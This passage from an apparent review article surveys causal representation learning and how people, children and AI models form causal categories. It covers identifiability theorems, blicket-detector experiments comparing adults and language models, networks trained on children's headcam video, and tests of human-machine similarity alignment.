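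Real probabilities are rarely exactly equal, so the algorithm looked for approximate matches. It trained a neural network to predict the temperature map from the wind map and grouped wind maps that led to similar predictions. Then it grouped the temperature maps by how typical they were of each wind group. The researchers set the number of groups to four for wind and four for temperature.

In one of the algorithm's temperature groups, about 75% of the weeks met the usual threshold for at least a mild El Niño, 0.5°C above normal in a standard region. In another, about 85% met the matching threshold for La Niña, the cold counterpart. The El Niño group occurred only when winds along the equator were unusually westerly, and then about a quarter of the time. Grouping the temperature maps by resemblance alone never matched this accuracy, even with 16 groups. When the researchers shuffled the weeks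 so that winds and temperatures no longer corresponded, the algorithm stopped finding El Niño, which shows that it had used the relation between wind and sea temperature and not just the resemblance between maps. *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (2015) gives a similar example with simulated brain recordings, where grouping the recordings by resemblance would have split the true causal groups in half.

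The data were all passively observed, though, and the sea also affects the wind. The theorem about merging groups does not cover such feedback, so the study does not show that these groups are causal. The choice of four groups was also somewhat arbitrary. With two or three, El Niño did not stand out, and with more it divided into subtypes. The threshold used for scoring was defined by people, as the answers in such tests often are, so the score could not show whether the algorithm had found a better category than El Niño.

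### Why passive data leave many answers

Causal feature learning needs someone to choose an effect. Causal representation learning instead tries to find all the hidden variables behind the data at once. It assumes that a few variables Z, some of which cause others, produce the observations X through an unknown function g:

X = g(Z)

For example, X might be the pixels of photographs of a valley, and Z the rainfall and the height of the river. The learner sees only the photographs and has to recover both variables and the causal arrow from rainfall to river height.

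A learner cannot settle this from passive data. Suppose the river's height is the sum of rain and snowmelt. The learner could describe each photograph by rain and river height, with an arrow between them, or by rain and snowmelt, with no arrow. Both descriptions reproduce the photographs perfectly.

The problem remains even if the hidden variables do not affect each other. Let A and B be independent normal variables with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Then (A + B)/√2 and (A − B)/√2 are also independent and have the same distribution, so no amount of passive data can show which pair is the true one. Natural latents avoid the problem, but only for variables that can be worked out from any one of several separate parts of the data.

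An intervention can distinguish the two descriptions. If somebody raises A by 3, only one variable changes in the description that uses A and B, while both variables in the other description rise by 3/√2, or about 2.1. A learner who knows that the intervention affected only one variable can rule out the second description.

### A uniqueness theorem

A problem has identifiability if the data and the stated assumptions leave only one answer, up to harmless relabelling. von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues (2023), in *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions*, proved this for any number of hidden variables, without assuming a particular form for the causes or for g. Their theorem assumes that:

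- the learner knows how many hidden variables there are, each is a single number, and they do not cause one another in a loop
- g is smooth, has no random noise, is the same in every dataset and never gives the same observation for different hidden values
- hidden variables are independent of one another only where the arrows imply it, so that no influences cancel out exactly
- each dataset comes from an intervention that sets one variable at random, cutting it off from its usual causes
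- every variable has at least one pair of datasets with two different interventions on it, and the learner knows which datasets form pairs but not which variable each pair concerns
- all the probability densities are smooth and never zero, and as the variable increases, the ratio of the two densities in a pair always rises or always falls.

Any model that meets these assumptions and fits all the datasets has the true variables and arrows. Three hidden variables would require six datasets.

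The proof works because the datasets come in pairs. Suppose the hidden variable V is set by a draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 in one dataset of a pair and mean 1 in the other, with standard deviation 1 in both. Nothing else differs between the datasets. If we divide a photograph's probability density in the second dataset by its density in the first, everything except V cancels, and the ratio is e^(V − 1/2). When V is 2, the photograph is e^1.5, or about 4.5, times as likely in the second dataset. A learner who can estimate this ratio from the photographs has therefore found V without being told what it is.

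The learner is not given the two distributions, so it recovers V only up to rescaling. It might find the river's height in feet, or the logarithm of the height. It also can't identify which variable people call "river". Von Kügelgen and colleagues showed that interventions cannot remove these ambiguities, because every intervention on the true variables has an equally simple counterpart on the relabelled and rescaled ones. Relabelling and rescaling do not change the strength of each causal influence, measured in information.

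Sometimes a learner can recover only groups of variables. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) describes this weaker result, in which each recovered group matches one true group but the variables within it remain mixed. For example, a learner might separate the weather variables from the river variables without separating rain from wind.

### Weaker assumptions

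Few real datasets meet all of these conditions, and later work has relaxed several of them. Varici, Acartürk and colleagues (2024), in *Score-based Causal Representation Learning*, showed that the learner doesn't need to know which datasets form pairs if it also has passive data. If each observation is a weighted sum of the hidden variables, one intervention per variable is enough.

These results require interventions that cut a variable off from its causes, like a dam that holds a river at a randomly chosen height whatever the rainfall. A "soft" intervention only changes how a variable responds to its causes, as a drainage channel changes how the river responds to rain. With soft interventions, Varici and colleagues could in general guarantee only that each recovered variable is some mixture of the true variable and its direct and indirect causes.

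*Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (Ng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) allows interventions that are soft, have unknown targets and change several variables at once. Its method can still recover every arrow, but a variable may remain mixed with some of its direct causes. For example, if rain feeds a river and also floods the same fields that the river floods, the learner's "river" may be partly rain. Under these weaker assumptions, the theorem requires at least 16 sufficiently different datasets for three hidden variables that are all directly connected, and it restricts how chance enters the causal relations.

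*Beyond identifiability* (Lee, Jin and Aragam, 2026) reduced the number of experiments needed, showing that a number of interventions proportional to the logarithm of the number of variables can be enough, even if nobody designs them carefully. This is plausible because one experiment can change several variables at once. Ten experiments can produce 1,023 different patterns of which experiments affected a variable, enough to tell 1,023 variables apart. The paper also gives guarantees for limited data, whereas many uniqueness theorems assume that the learner knows the distributions exactly.

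Comparing different kinds of things can sometimes replace interventions. Zheng, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts*, proved that a learner can identify hidden concepts by comparing sufficiently diverse classes. They likened this to a child comparing cats, dogs and birds to arrive at "furry" and "has wings". When the classes are not diverse enough to identify every concept, the learner may still identify some. But the proof starts from examples already divided into classes, which a learner without labels would first have to find.

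### A test with known answers

A theorem can show that the right answer is unique without providing an algorithm that finds it. Testing an algorithm is difficult because it requires knowing the true variables. According to *CausalVerse* (2025), researchers have tended to use either simple artificial data or indirect tests on real data. *Causal Representation Learning with Instantaneous and Lagged Relations via Nonstationarity* (2026) uses both. On artificial data, the variables its method found had an average correlation of about 0.95 with the true ones. On real data, where the true variables were unknown, it tested only how well the method helped with forecasting.

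Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, built a real system in which the variables to be recovered were already known. It was a closed tunnel with a coloured light at one end and a camera at the other. Five settings controlled the picture: the brightness of the red, green and blue lights, and the angles of two filters that dim the light depending on how they are turned relative to each other. The researchers chose the settings to fit each algorithm's assumptions about causes and interventions. An ordinary neural network trained on the correct settings could work out all five from the pictures, so the pictures contained the necessary information.

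All three algorithms that they tested failed to recover the settings consistently:

- One had 60,000 pictures, including 10,000 for an intervention on each setting. Its variables had an average correlation of 0.285 with the true ones, and it drew very different arrows each time it started afresh. On simulated pictures without noise, the correlation was 0.891.
- Another compared the pictures with separate sensor readings. It recovered the colours but not the angles of the filters, although some of the sensors measured those angles almost perfectly.
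- The third learned from sequences in which it knew which setting had changed at each step. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.09 on the real data and 0.12 on the simulated data.

The first algorithm probably failed because of noise in the light and the camera, since it did well without noise. The other two failures are harder to explain. Gamella and colleagues could not rule out unsuitable network designs or too little data. They tested one algorithm from each of three families, so their results don't show that every method would fail. But the real system was much simpler than most scenes a robot's camera would record, so a method that fails on it is unlikely to find the causes of events in a busy street.

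### The variables of physics

Physics offers another test, because physicists agree on many of the variables. In 2022 Boyuan Chen, Hod Lipson and colleagues published a system that analyzes video of a moving object and finds a small set of numbers sufficient to predict what happens next. Physicists describe a double pendulum, which has one arm hanging from another, with four numbers: the angle and speed of each arm. The system estimated that about 4.7 were necessary. Two of the variables it found roughly followed the angles of the arms, but the researchers could not interpret the other two. When they restarted the system, it found a different set of variables, though the number of variables stayed the same.

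We would expect this from the argument about passive data, because any reversible transformation of the four numbers predicts the pendulum's motion equally well. If the system's variables captured the pendulum's full state, we could compute a physicist's angles from them, even though no single variable was an angle.

In 2025 Keyon Vafa and colleagues tested whether a neural network that predicts orbits had found Newton's force of gravity. They trained it on simulated planets until it predicted their paths accurately, then trained it further on examples of the forces. It predicted other forces poorly. The formula that best summarised its predictions was not Newton's law, and it changed from one sample of solar systems to another.

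Predicting orbits accurately does not require the concept of force. Kepler described the planets' paths decades before Newton explained them. A planet twice as heavy feels twice the force but follows almost the same path. The network may have learned something closer to Kepler's description, or a collection of shortcuts. In the test, it did not readily extend what it had learned to force, though force might still be computable from its internal numbers.

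### A child and an algorithm

A child learns which blocks activate a blicket detector after seeing them placed on it a few times, while the algorithms tested on the light tunnel failed even with tens of thousands of images. But the child and the algorithms were solving different problems and had different kinds of help.

| Learner | Given at the start | Interventions | Who chooses them |
|---|---|---|---|
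| Child in the first blicket task | Four separate blocks and a machine with an obvious effect | Eight, two for each block | The experimenter |
| Causal feature learning | Raw states and a chosen effect | One tested state for each group found by watching, and more to refine the result | The researchers at first, then partly the algorithm |
| Learner in the 2023 uniqueness theorem | Unlabelled observations, the number of hidden variables and which datasets form pairs | Two for each hidden variable | Whoever produced the datasets |
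| System that watches a pendulum | Video | None | Nobody |

The child can already pick out the blocks. She also sees the same box just before and just after a block touches it, so she can attribute any sudden change in the box to the block. Von Kügelgen and colleagues point out that such matched views of one situation are harder to obtain than the separate datasets their theorem uses, whose photographs are not paired across datasets. A fair comparison would give the child thousands of unrelated photographs of the box and no chance to touch it.

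A child can also choose her own tests, as preschoolers did when they tried unfamiliar blocks on a magnetic board, and as language model agents do in simulated blicket tasks. Algorithms that can choose their next experiment have a similar advantage, and the one that altered images improved greatly when it did so. The uniqueness theorems describe learners that must accept interventions made by someone else.

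### Whose variables the theorems are about

A method that worked perfectly in the light tunnel would recover the brightness of three lights and the angles of two filters. A person looking at the same picture would more likely see a dim purple disc. "Purple" depends on several lights together, and "dim" depends on the lights and on the angle between the filters, so both would fail a test that compared variables with the settings. Apart from noise, the settings determine how purple and how dim the disc is, but the theorem doesn't determine where purple ends and blue begins.

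*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) notes that causal representation learning generally assumes that variables people can interpret generated the data. This assumption is reasonable for a tunnel whose builders named its controls. Nobody designed the climate or a crowd, and the variables that produce their behaviour may have no human names. A uniqueness theorem guarantees only that the learner finds the variables that generated the data. These variables match human categories only if people already sort the world by them.

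The same limit applies to the four surfaces. Suppose the machine lights up when a block's surface conducts electricity. Someone covers a block with graphite, which conducts electricity but is not a metal, and the machine lights up with probability 0.9. Causal feature learning will group graphite with copper and steel, which is correct for this machine. Someone who had been calling that group "metal" would be wrong about graphite.

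## People and machines on the same learning tasks

Researchers have built computer versions of the blicket detector that give people and machines the same objects and the same chance to test them. This allows a fairer comparison than the one between a child and the algorithms in the light tunnel. The learner must work out which objects are blickets and whether the rule is disjunctive (one blicket is enough to activate the detector) or conjunctive (the blickets must be on the detector together).

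### Early comparisons

In *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models* (2022), Kosoy, Liu and colleagues let 85 children aged four and five explore a virtual detector with three objects. The children first watched a video of two other detectors. Some saw the two detectors follow different rules, while others saw ambiguous evidence. On average, the children lit the new detector within half a minute but kept exploring for about three minutes. Of those who had seen both rules, 71% produced enough evidence to determine how the detector worked, compared with 32% of the others.

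Programs that chose the most informative tests needed only about four. The children were less efficient, partly because they seemed to be considering more possibilities than the programs, which considered only the two rules. About two-thirds of the children put the same objects on the detector in a different order, and many repeated a test, as if the detector might be unreliable.

Kosoy, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding How Machines Can Learn Causal Overhypotheses*, tested reinforcement learning programs, which learn by trial and reward. Even after up to 3 million training steps, the programs did badly on arrangements left out of training, so they seem to have mostly memorised the ones they trained on. The language models GPT-3 and PaLM were given written descriptions of the demonstrations. They nearly always picked the right rule if the demonstrations had shown both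 rules, but GPT-3 often named too many objects as blickets, including some that belonged to other detectors.

*Comparing Machines and Children* (2023) found that Google's language model LaMDA did worse on causal reasoning than on any other type of task taken from child psychology. It suggested that this kind of learning may require exploring the real world, not just learning from language. Later language models have done much better on blicket tasks, which counts against this explanation, at least for these tasks.

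### Models that expect one cause to be enough

*Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases* (GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) turns the detector into a text game. The text describes a room with a machine and four or eight objects, two of which are blickets. With each action, the model can put one object on the machine or take one off, and it then reads whether the light is on. After at most 32 actions, it must label each object as a blicket or not, and a trial counts as correct only if every label is right. The researchers tested GPT-4o, models from DeepSeek and several smaller models, with different instructions.

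The models did worse with eight objects than with four, and systematically worse with the conjunctive rule. One reason is that they chose uninformative tests. With eight objects there are 256 possible sets of blickets and two possible rules, which makes 512 possible explanations. The figures GX-Chen and colleagues report imply that each model had roughly the following average number of explanations left at the end.

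| Who chose the tests | Disjunctive rule | Conjunctive rule |
|---|---|---|
| A program that computes the best next action | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 1.5 | 40 |
| DeepSeek-chat | 13 | 34 |
| DeepSeek-reasoner | 23 | 65 |
| A program that acts at random | 30 | 64 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 97 | 104 |

The models also gave wrong answers when they had good evidence. When the researchers gave them the tests chosen by the best program, all of them improved, but only DeepSeek-reasoner came close to a perfect score. GPT-4o still did worse with the conjunctive rule. In one trial, it wrongly wrote that a blicket had lit the machine by itself and concluded that the other blicket was inert. Three-and-a-half-year-olds who sorted blocks by looks misremembered in a similar way. However, GX-Chen and colleagues caution that a model's written reasoning may not show how it reached its answer.

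They also gave the models a text version of the experiment in which children learned the conjunctive rule better than adults. Even after reading evidence that the machine needed two blickets, most models answered as adults tend to, treating an object that didn't activate the machine by itself as having no effect.

GX-Chen and colleagues suggest that the models may have absorbed this bias from text written by adults, but they did not test this. To counter the bias, they asked the models to list many different hypotheses, removed the duplicates, and told the models to choose actions that would eliminate as many hypotheses as possible. This gives every listed hypothesis the same initial probability, including those the models would normally neglect. With enough hypotheses on the list, the models did as well with the conjunctive rule as with the disjunctive one.

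### What one test can reveal

Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, gave a similar task to 306 adults and six language models. There were four objects, and those that could turn on the machine were called "nexioms". Any of the 16 possible sets of objects could be the nexioms, under either rule, so there were 32 possible explanations. The researchers measured the information gained from each test in bits:

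information gained = log₂(explanations left before the test / explanations left after it)

Suppose a participant first puts objects 1 and 2 on the machine. With a disjunctive rule, the machine lights if at least one of them is a nexiom, which is true of 12 of the 16 sets. With a conjunctive rule, it lights only if neither of the other two objects is a nexiom, which is true of 4 sets. (These 4 include the set with no nexioms. By convention, a conjunctive machine always lights for that set and a disjunctive one never does.) In total, 16 explanations predict a light and 16 predict none. Either result leaves 16 of the 32 explanations, so the participant gains log₂(32/16) = 1 bit.

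Testing object 1 alone is slightly less informative. Only 10 of the 32 explanations predict a light, so the gain is 1.68 bits if the machine lights and 0.54 bits if it doesn't. The average is (10/32) × 1.68 + (22/32) × 0.54 = 0.90 bits.

The difference grows if the participant then tests every object alone. Suppose that objects 1 and 2 are the nexioms. If the rule is disjunctive, the four tests leave one explanation. If it is conjunctive, the machine never lights and 12 explanations remain. The result reverses for a participant who tests all four objects together and then each set of three. Those tests leave one explanation if the rule is conjunctive and 12 if it is disjunctive.

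Samiei and colleagues think conjunctive machines take more tests because their results are more ambiguous. The calculation suggests that the difference depends on how the learner starts. Any plan for testing one kind of machine has a mirror image that works equally well for the other. Adults typically started with single objects and gradually moved to pairs, which suits a disjunctive machine. The most successful adults soon turned to carefully chosen combinations.

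### 306 adults and six models

Samiei and colleagues put 102 adults in each of three groups and gave half of each group a conjunctive machine. People in the first group chose their own tests. Each person in the second group watched the tests and results of someone in the first. People in the third group proposed tests but received the results of someone else's tests.

With the conjunctive machine, 69% of the adults who chose their own tests identified exactly the right objects, compared with 45% of those who watched, although they saw the same evidence, and 12% of those who proposed tests. The shares who chose the right rule were 82%, 69% and 57%, in the same order. All three groups generally did better with the disjunctive machine.

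Adults learn conjunctive rules much better when they can test their own ideas and see what happens, so they are not as bad at it as the earlier experiments might suggest. Samiei and colleagues conclude that planning a test helps only if the result comes from that test. But the 12% figure may also reflect confusion, because someone who plans to test objects 1 and 2 and then sees the result of a test on object 3 could easily credit that result to the wrong objects.

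The six models chose their own tests, as the first group of adults did. Each model had 24 trials with each rule, and the table shows how often it got both the objects and the rule right.

| Learner | Conjunctive rule | Disjunctive rule |
|---|---|---|
| Adults who chose their own tests | 34 of 51 (67%) | 48 of 51 (94%) |
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 (92%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| GPT-5-mini | 15 of 24 (63%) | 23 of 24 (96%) |
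| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 24 (42%) | 19 of 24 (79%) |
| DeepSeek-reasoner | 8 of 24 (33%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| o4-mini | 6 of 24 (25%) | 18 of 24 (75%) |
| DeepSeek-chat | 1 of 24 (4%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |

All six models did worse with the conjunctive rule, but GPT-5 did better than the average adult with both rules. Samiei and colleagues emphasize that even strong models generally did worse with the conjunctive rule than the top human performers, but they defined that group as people who got everything right, so no model could have beaten it. In the conjunctive trials it solved, GPT-5 also used slightly fewer tests than successful adults (10.4 versus 11.2).

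The models' percentages are less precise than 24 trials would suggest. There are only six ways to choose two nexioms from four objects, and the researchers ran each four times, with settings that make a model give nearly the same answer every time.

### Testing only what fits the guess

Choosing good tests is hard for people too. In a 1960 experiment, the psychologist Peter Wason told 29 people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a hidden rule, and asked them to find it by proposing other triples. The rule was that the numbers increase. Only six people were right the first time they announced an answer. For every triple that fitted their own guess, these six had proposed 1.79 that contradicted it, compared with 0.24 for the others.

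The same habit could leave a learner with the wrong causal category. In the table of steel, brass, stone and sponge objects, only the metal ones start the machine. Someone who guesses "steel" and tests only steel objects will see the machine start every time and never discover that brass works too. The habit does no harm if the guess is too broad, because someone who guesses "hard things" will find the mistake by testing a stone.

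In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 11 language models number puzzles like Wason's and found that the models, too, tended to choose tests that fitted their guesses. They also gave six of the models 192 blicket puzzles, testing some both with and without step-by-step reasoning. These puzzles had up to eight objects, and some followed a third rule, under which exactly one blicket must be on the machine. The share of puzzles solved ranged from 11% for a small model without step-by-step reasoning to 80% for the best model. The scoring was lenient, because a model had 45 rounds and succeeded if it gave the right answer in any of them.

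In both kinds of puzzle, models that more often tried to disprove their own guesses tended to solve more. Jhaveri and colleagues therefore told models to pick a feature of their current guess and test its opposite, an instruction psychologists had used with people. This raised Qwen3-32B's success on the blicket puzzles from 57% to 86% when it reasoned step by step. Training the model to test opposites in this way on number puzzles alone raised its success on blicket puzzles to 77%. The instruction made almost no difference on average for models that did not reason step by step.

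### The same score and different mistakes

Two learners can get the same score but fail on different problems. Suppose a person and a machine each solve 75 of 100 puzzles. If their failures were unrelated, we would expect them to agree, meaning both succeed or both fail, on 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of the puzzles. If they fail on the same 25, they agree on all 100. If they never fail on the same puzzle, they agree on only 50. Correcting that 50% for chance agreement, as the adjusted Rand index does, gives (0.5 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625) = −0.33.

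Similar scores are weak evidence of similar categories. GPT-5-mini's scores on the nexiom task, 63% and 96%, are close to the adults' 67% and 94%. Samiei and colleagues compared the kinds of mistake that people and models made, though not puzzle by puzzle. When a model chose the wrong objects, it was usually wrong about just one of the four, which was less common among people. With the conjunctive machine, 16% of the adults got both the rule and the objects wrong, and another 16% knew the rule but chose the wrong objects.

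If the conjunctive rule applies, a learner who wrongly adds an inert object to the set can still start the machine by putting the whole set on it. But leaving out even one nexiom will keep the machine from starting.

Sreejan Kumar and colleagues had earlier compared people and neural networks on tasks generated by simple rules and on tasks with similar statistics but no such rules. People did better on the tasks with rules, and the networks did better on the others. An average over all the tasks could hide this difference.

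People and language models also differ when they judge two possible causes of one effect. Suppose that a break-in and a strong wind each happen on 10% of nights, independently, and that an alarm goes off whenever either happens and at no other time. If the alarm rings, the probability of a break-in is 0.1/0.19 = 0.53. If we then learn that the wind was strong, the probability falls back to 0.1, because the wind alone would have set off the alarm. Psychologists call this explaining away. People usually lower their estimate too little. They also tend to treat one cause as evidence for the other even when they know nothing about the effect.

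*Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* compared more than 20 language models with people on 11 judgements of this type. Most models did not share these two biases and followed the stated rules more closely than people did. People seemed to allow for causes that the problem had not mentioned. For example, someone might suspect that burglars prefer windy nights, which would make a strong wind some evidence of a break-in.

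So the models, like adults, expect one cause to be enough, but most of them weigh two causes differently than adults do. A shared bias on one task doesn't show that a model has the same general expectations as people. The second difference could also lead to different categories, because a learner who assumes there are unmentioned causes may group things by a hidden cause that a learner who keeps to the stated facts wouldn't consider.

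### When the rule changes

In most of these experiments, the possible rules are simple and stay the same throughout a trial. Alderete, Benthall and colleagues (2026), in *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning*, changed the rule partway through, so a learner had to realise that its old explanation no longer worked. They ran 1,085 trials of this and other conditions with agents based on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some agents had two additions. One guided the agent through stages of testing single objects, testing combinations, reviewing its hypotheses and checking its answer. The other checked for signs that the rule had changed and, if it found any, prompted the agent to investigate.

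The guided stages accounted for 94% of the improvement in accuracy. The monitor helped mainly by stopping agents from settling on the old rule too early. But the agents didn't have to come up with the idea that a rule might change, because the designers had written it into the monitor. The additions gave no reliable benefit when the order of the objects mattered or when the machine worked only some of the time. Kosoy and colleagues' four- and five-year-olds seemed to check for both possibilities without prompting. Alderete and colleagues all list the company Amigo AI as an affiliation, and the paper was still under review in April 2026.

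### Tasks the models may have read about

Blicket experiments date from 2000, so the text used to train large language models probably includes descriptions of them. A model could have learned from papers that some objects start the machine, that the rule is usually disjunctive or conjunctive, and that adults tend to miss the conjunctive one. A good score might then reflect knowledge of the experiment more than an ability to learn causes.

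Samiei and colleagues invented the word "nexiom" to reduce the influence of such knowledge, and they excluded four people who had done this kind of task before. Jhaveri and colleagues refer only to a "device" and "relevant objects" in their instructions. However, a model that has read about blickets could still recognise the task from its structure.

A model could not have memorised the answers, since the blickets vary from trial to trial. It still has to choose tests and draw the right conclusion from the results. But it could have learned a good method and a short list of possible rules from text. An adult who had read the same papers would have the same advantage, so this is mainly a problem for comparisons with people who have not read them. It is a more serious problem for the broader claim that a model could find a new kind of causal rule by itself. Tests with unfamiliar rules, such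 as one that changes halfway through, are better evidence for that claim.

The same objection applies to the machines' failures. If the models prefer disjunctive rules because they were trained on human writing, that preference is weak evidence of what a machine would expect if it had learned directly from the world. Researchers could test whether the preference comes from the text by training one model on ordinary text and another on text in which most effects need several causes, then giving both the nexiom task.

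Such an experiment would be easier with small models, whose training text researchers can control. Alderete and colleagues cite *BabyReasoningBench*, a 2026 benchmark by Dhole that includes blicket problems and tests small language models trained on child-sized amounts of text. The larger of these models do better, but they are still far from revising their hypotheses flexibly. The larger models in the blicket experiments described here date from 2025 or earlier, and stronger ones have come out since. GPT-5's results suggest that the performance gap between the two rules may already be closing, but a task with four objects and two rules leaves little room for a better model to outscore GPT-5.

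## Whether models trained on everyday data form human-like categories

In the blicket tasks, the objects came already separated, and each test of the machine had a clear result. Footage from a camera on a child's head is messier, with blurred floors, moving hands and half-hidden toys. A network that learns from this footage has no list of objects, and nobody tells it when it is right, so any categories it forms must come from the footage and its own design.

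### Learning from a child's view

In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) trained a network called V-JEPA on 472 hours of video from cameras that three children wore for about two hours a week between the ages of 6 and 32 months. V-JEPA learns by predicting its own compressed description of hidden parts of a video, rather than their pixels.

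They then tested it on pairs of videos, one showing a possible event and the other an impossible one, such as an object that stops existing while out of sight. Scoring works as in the infant benchmark, with prediction error as the measure of surprise, so guessing scores 50%.

| Learner | Training video | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 472 hours from children's cameras | 50% |
| VideoMAE, a network of another design | The same children's footage | 53% |
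| V-JEPA | 128 hours of online tutorials | 54% |
| V-JEPA 2 | More than 1.73 million hours of mixed video | 52% |
| People | | 96% |

The largest training set was about 3,700 times the size of the children's footage and brought no clear gain. Su and colleagues suggest that the networks may lack the experience of acting on things, since children push and drop objects and see what happens. They also point out that their 472 hours of footage is a small part of what a child sees. A child awake for ten hours a day would see that much in seven weeks. Because every network scored close to chance, the test can't show whether training on children's footage works better or worse than training on internet video.

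Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) got much better results from similar footage in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*. They used 868 hours, or roughly three months of waking life, from 34 children aged about five months to five years. Their network is given one frame and a random 10% of another from less than half a second later, and has to predict the rest of the second frame. The first frame already shows what everything looks like, so the visible patches of the second mainly help the network work out what has moved.

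After training the network, the researchers test it by changing its input. To find a cup's edges, they shift one small patch of the cup and look at what the network predicts. If it predicts that the rest of the cup will move and the table will stay still, they count the pixels that move as one object. This method treats an object as a hidden cause that makes its parts move together, and finds that cause through something close to an intervention.

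The network correctly judged which of two points was farther away more than 90% of the time. It found object boundaries about as well as some networks trained on images labelled by people, though not as well as the best of them. On a physics test with a hand and one or two objects, it scored close to 100% in almost every category, such as what happens to an object when the hand removes its support. A version trained on only 132 hours of data from one child did about as well on most tasks.

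These results are compatible with the failures Su and colleagues found, because the tests differ. The physics test covers a fraction of a second and counts a prediction as correct if it is closer to the real outcome than to the starting frame. It does not test object permanence, which requires memory over many frames. However, a V-JEPA network trained on the same children's footage scored well below 100% on this easier test, so the learner's design mattered as well as the test's difficulty.

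Aw and colleagues see their network as a middle position in the debate about what is inborn. The architecture, the learning rule and the procedures for probing the network are fixed in advance, and the network learns everything else. They argue that this challenges accounts on which infants start with many innate concepts. But the designers supplied the procedure "move a patch and see what moves with it", which already contains much of the idea of an object. The network also does not form most of the categories in earlier sections. It can separate a cup from a table, but Aw and colleagues leave open how a learner would group cups together or name them.

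### Which one is the odd one out

Researchers often use the odd-one-out task to compare whole systems of categories. The largest set of human choices on this task, which Demircan and colleagues also used, came from 12,340 people and covered 1,854 kinds of object.

Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, gave a version of the task to 77 language models. They asked each model roughly 35,000 questions about 128 of the objects, such as a lion, a banjo and a car, in the form "which of these two is more like the third?" They used the answers to build a map for each model that placed objects it judged similar close together. They then rotated and rescaled this map to fit the human one as closely as possible and measured how much of the human map it explained.

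Models trained to follow instructions matched people better than models trained only to predict text, and their maps put members of the same category closer together. Neither the number of parameters nor training on images as well as text made much difference. The advantage of instruction training may partly reflect the test, since a model that is bad at answering questions will produce a poor map whatever it has learned about the objects.

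Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues took a more direct approach in *Nature* in 2025, retraining existing image-processing networks to match human similarity judgements. In *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026) compared three of these networks before and after retraining, then added the context of a judgement, which people use and the networks lacked.

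Born and colleagues took their human data from a task in which people saw one image surrounded by eight others and chose the two most like it. They turned each answer into sets of three images, each containing the two chosen images and one the person had passed over, which they treated as the odd one out. The central image served as the context. Guessing would identify the odd one out 33.3% of the time.

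| Network and its original training | Original | Retrained on human judgements | Retrained, with context added |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, images with category labels | 38.6% | 57.9% | 67.2% |
| SigLIP, images with text | 47.1% | 57.1% | 68.5% |
| DINOv2, images alone | 53.6% | 57.7% | 68.7% |

Before retraining, the network that had learned from images alone matched people best. This fits poorly with the view that human-like categories come mainly from words, though people took and collected the images. After retraining, all three networks scored about the same. Even without full retraining, SigLIP's score rose to 58.2% when Born and colleagues fitted one simple rescaling of its original internal numbers to human choices. SigLIP already held much of the information that people use, but weighted it differently.

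Context helped because how alike two things seem to people is not fixed. In one example from the study, people saw images of a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart, with a deer as the context, and picked the canoe as the odd one out. A network with fixed similarities picked the dog because it grouped the cart and canoe as vehicles.

Context can change which image is left out. Suppose each image has a score for "animal" and one for "vehicle", and the similarity of two images is the product of their animal scores plus the product of their vehicle scores. If the dog has (1, 0), the canoe (0, 1) and the cart (0.6, 0.8), the cart's similarity is 0.6 to the dog and 0.8 to the canoe, so the dog is left out. If using the deer as the context image doubles the weight on "animal", the cart's similarity to the dog rises to 1.2 and the canoe is left out. Born and colleagues trained their model to set such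 weights from the context image.

The model learned these weights from about a million human choices, so its success does not show that a model could learn them from everyday images alone. Each original question also went to only one person, which makes it hard to say how close 69% is to the best possible score. Still, the result fits the finding that the Itzaj grouped animals differently when asked which were most alike than when asked which went together by nature. A score for how closely a machine's similarities match people's depends on the question people were asked.

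### Whether networks become more alike as they grow

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that neural networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become larger and more capable, even if some learn from images and others from text. If they are right, the categories of any capable machine should become easier to predict.

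Part of the evidence comes from comparing how image networks and language models place captioned pictures. For a photograph of a husky, we list the ten pictures that an image network places closest to it, and the ten captions that a language model places closest to its caption. If three of those pictures belong with three of those captions, the husky scores 0.3. The average score over all the pairs is a local measure, because it uses only near neighbours. A global measure, such as centred kernel alignment, compares the similarities among all the items. Huh and colleagues reported that both kinds of score rise with the size of the language model.

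Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that larger networks can get higher similarity scores by chance, for two reasons. First, a large network describes each item with more numbers, in some cases eight times as many as there were items in the test. With so many numbers and so few items, unrelated descriptions can look similar. Second, large networks have more layers, and researchers usually report the best match between any layer of one network and any layer of the other. If each pair of layers had a 1% chance of looking similar by accident, independently of the other pairs, the chance of at least one accidental match would be 4% for 4 pairs and 76% for 144.

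Their correction measures how much similarity chance alone produces. They shuffle the captions, so that the husky's picture might go with the caption of a bridge, and calculate the score again, including the search for the best layers. After many shuffles, they take a threshold that accidental scores exceed only about 5% of the time:

corrected score = (observed score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

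An observed score of 0.30 with a threshold of 0.20 becomes 0.10/0.80 = 0.125. Anything below the threshold becomes 0.

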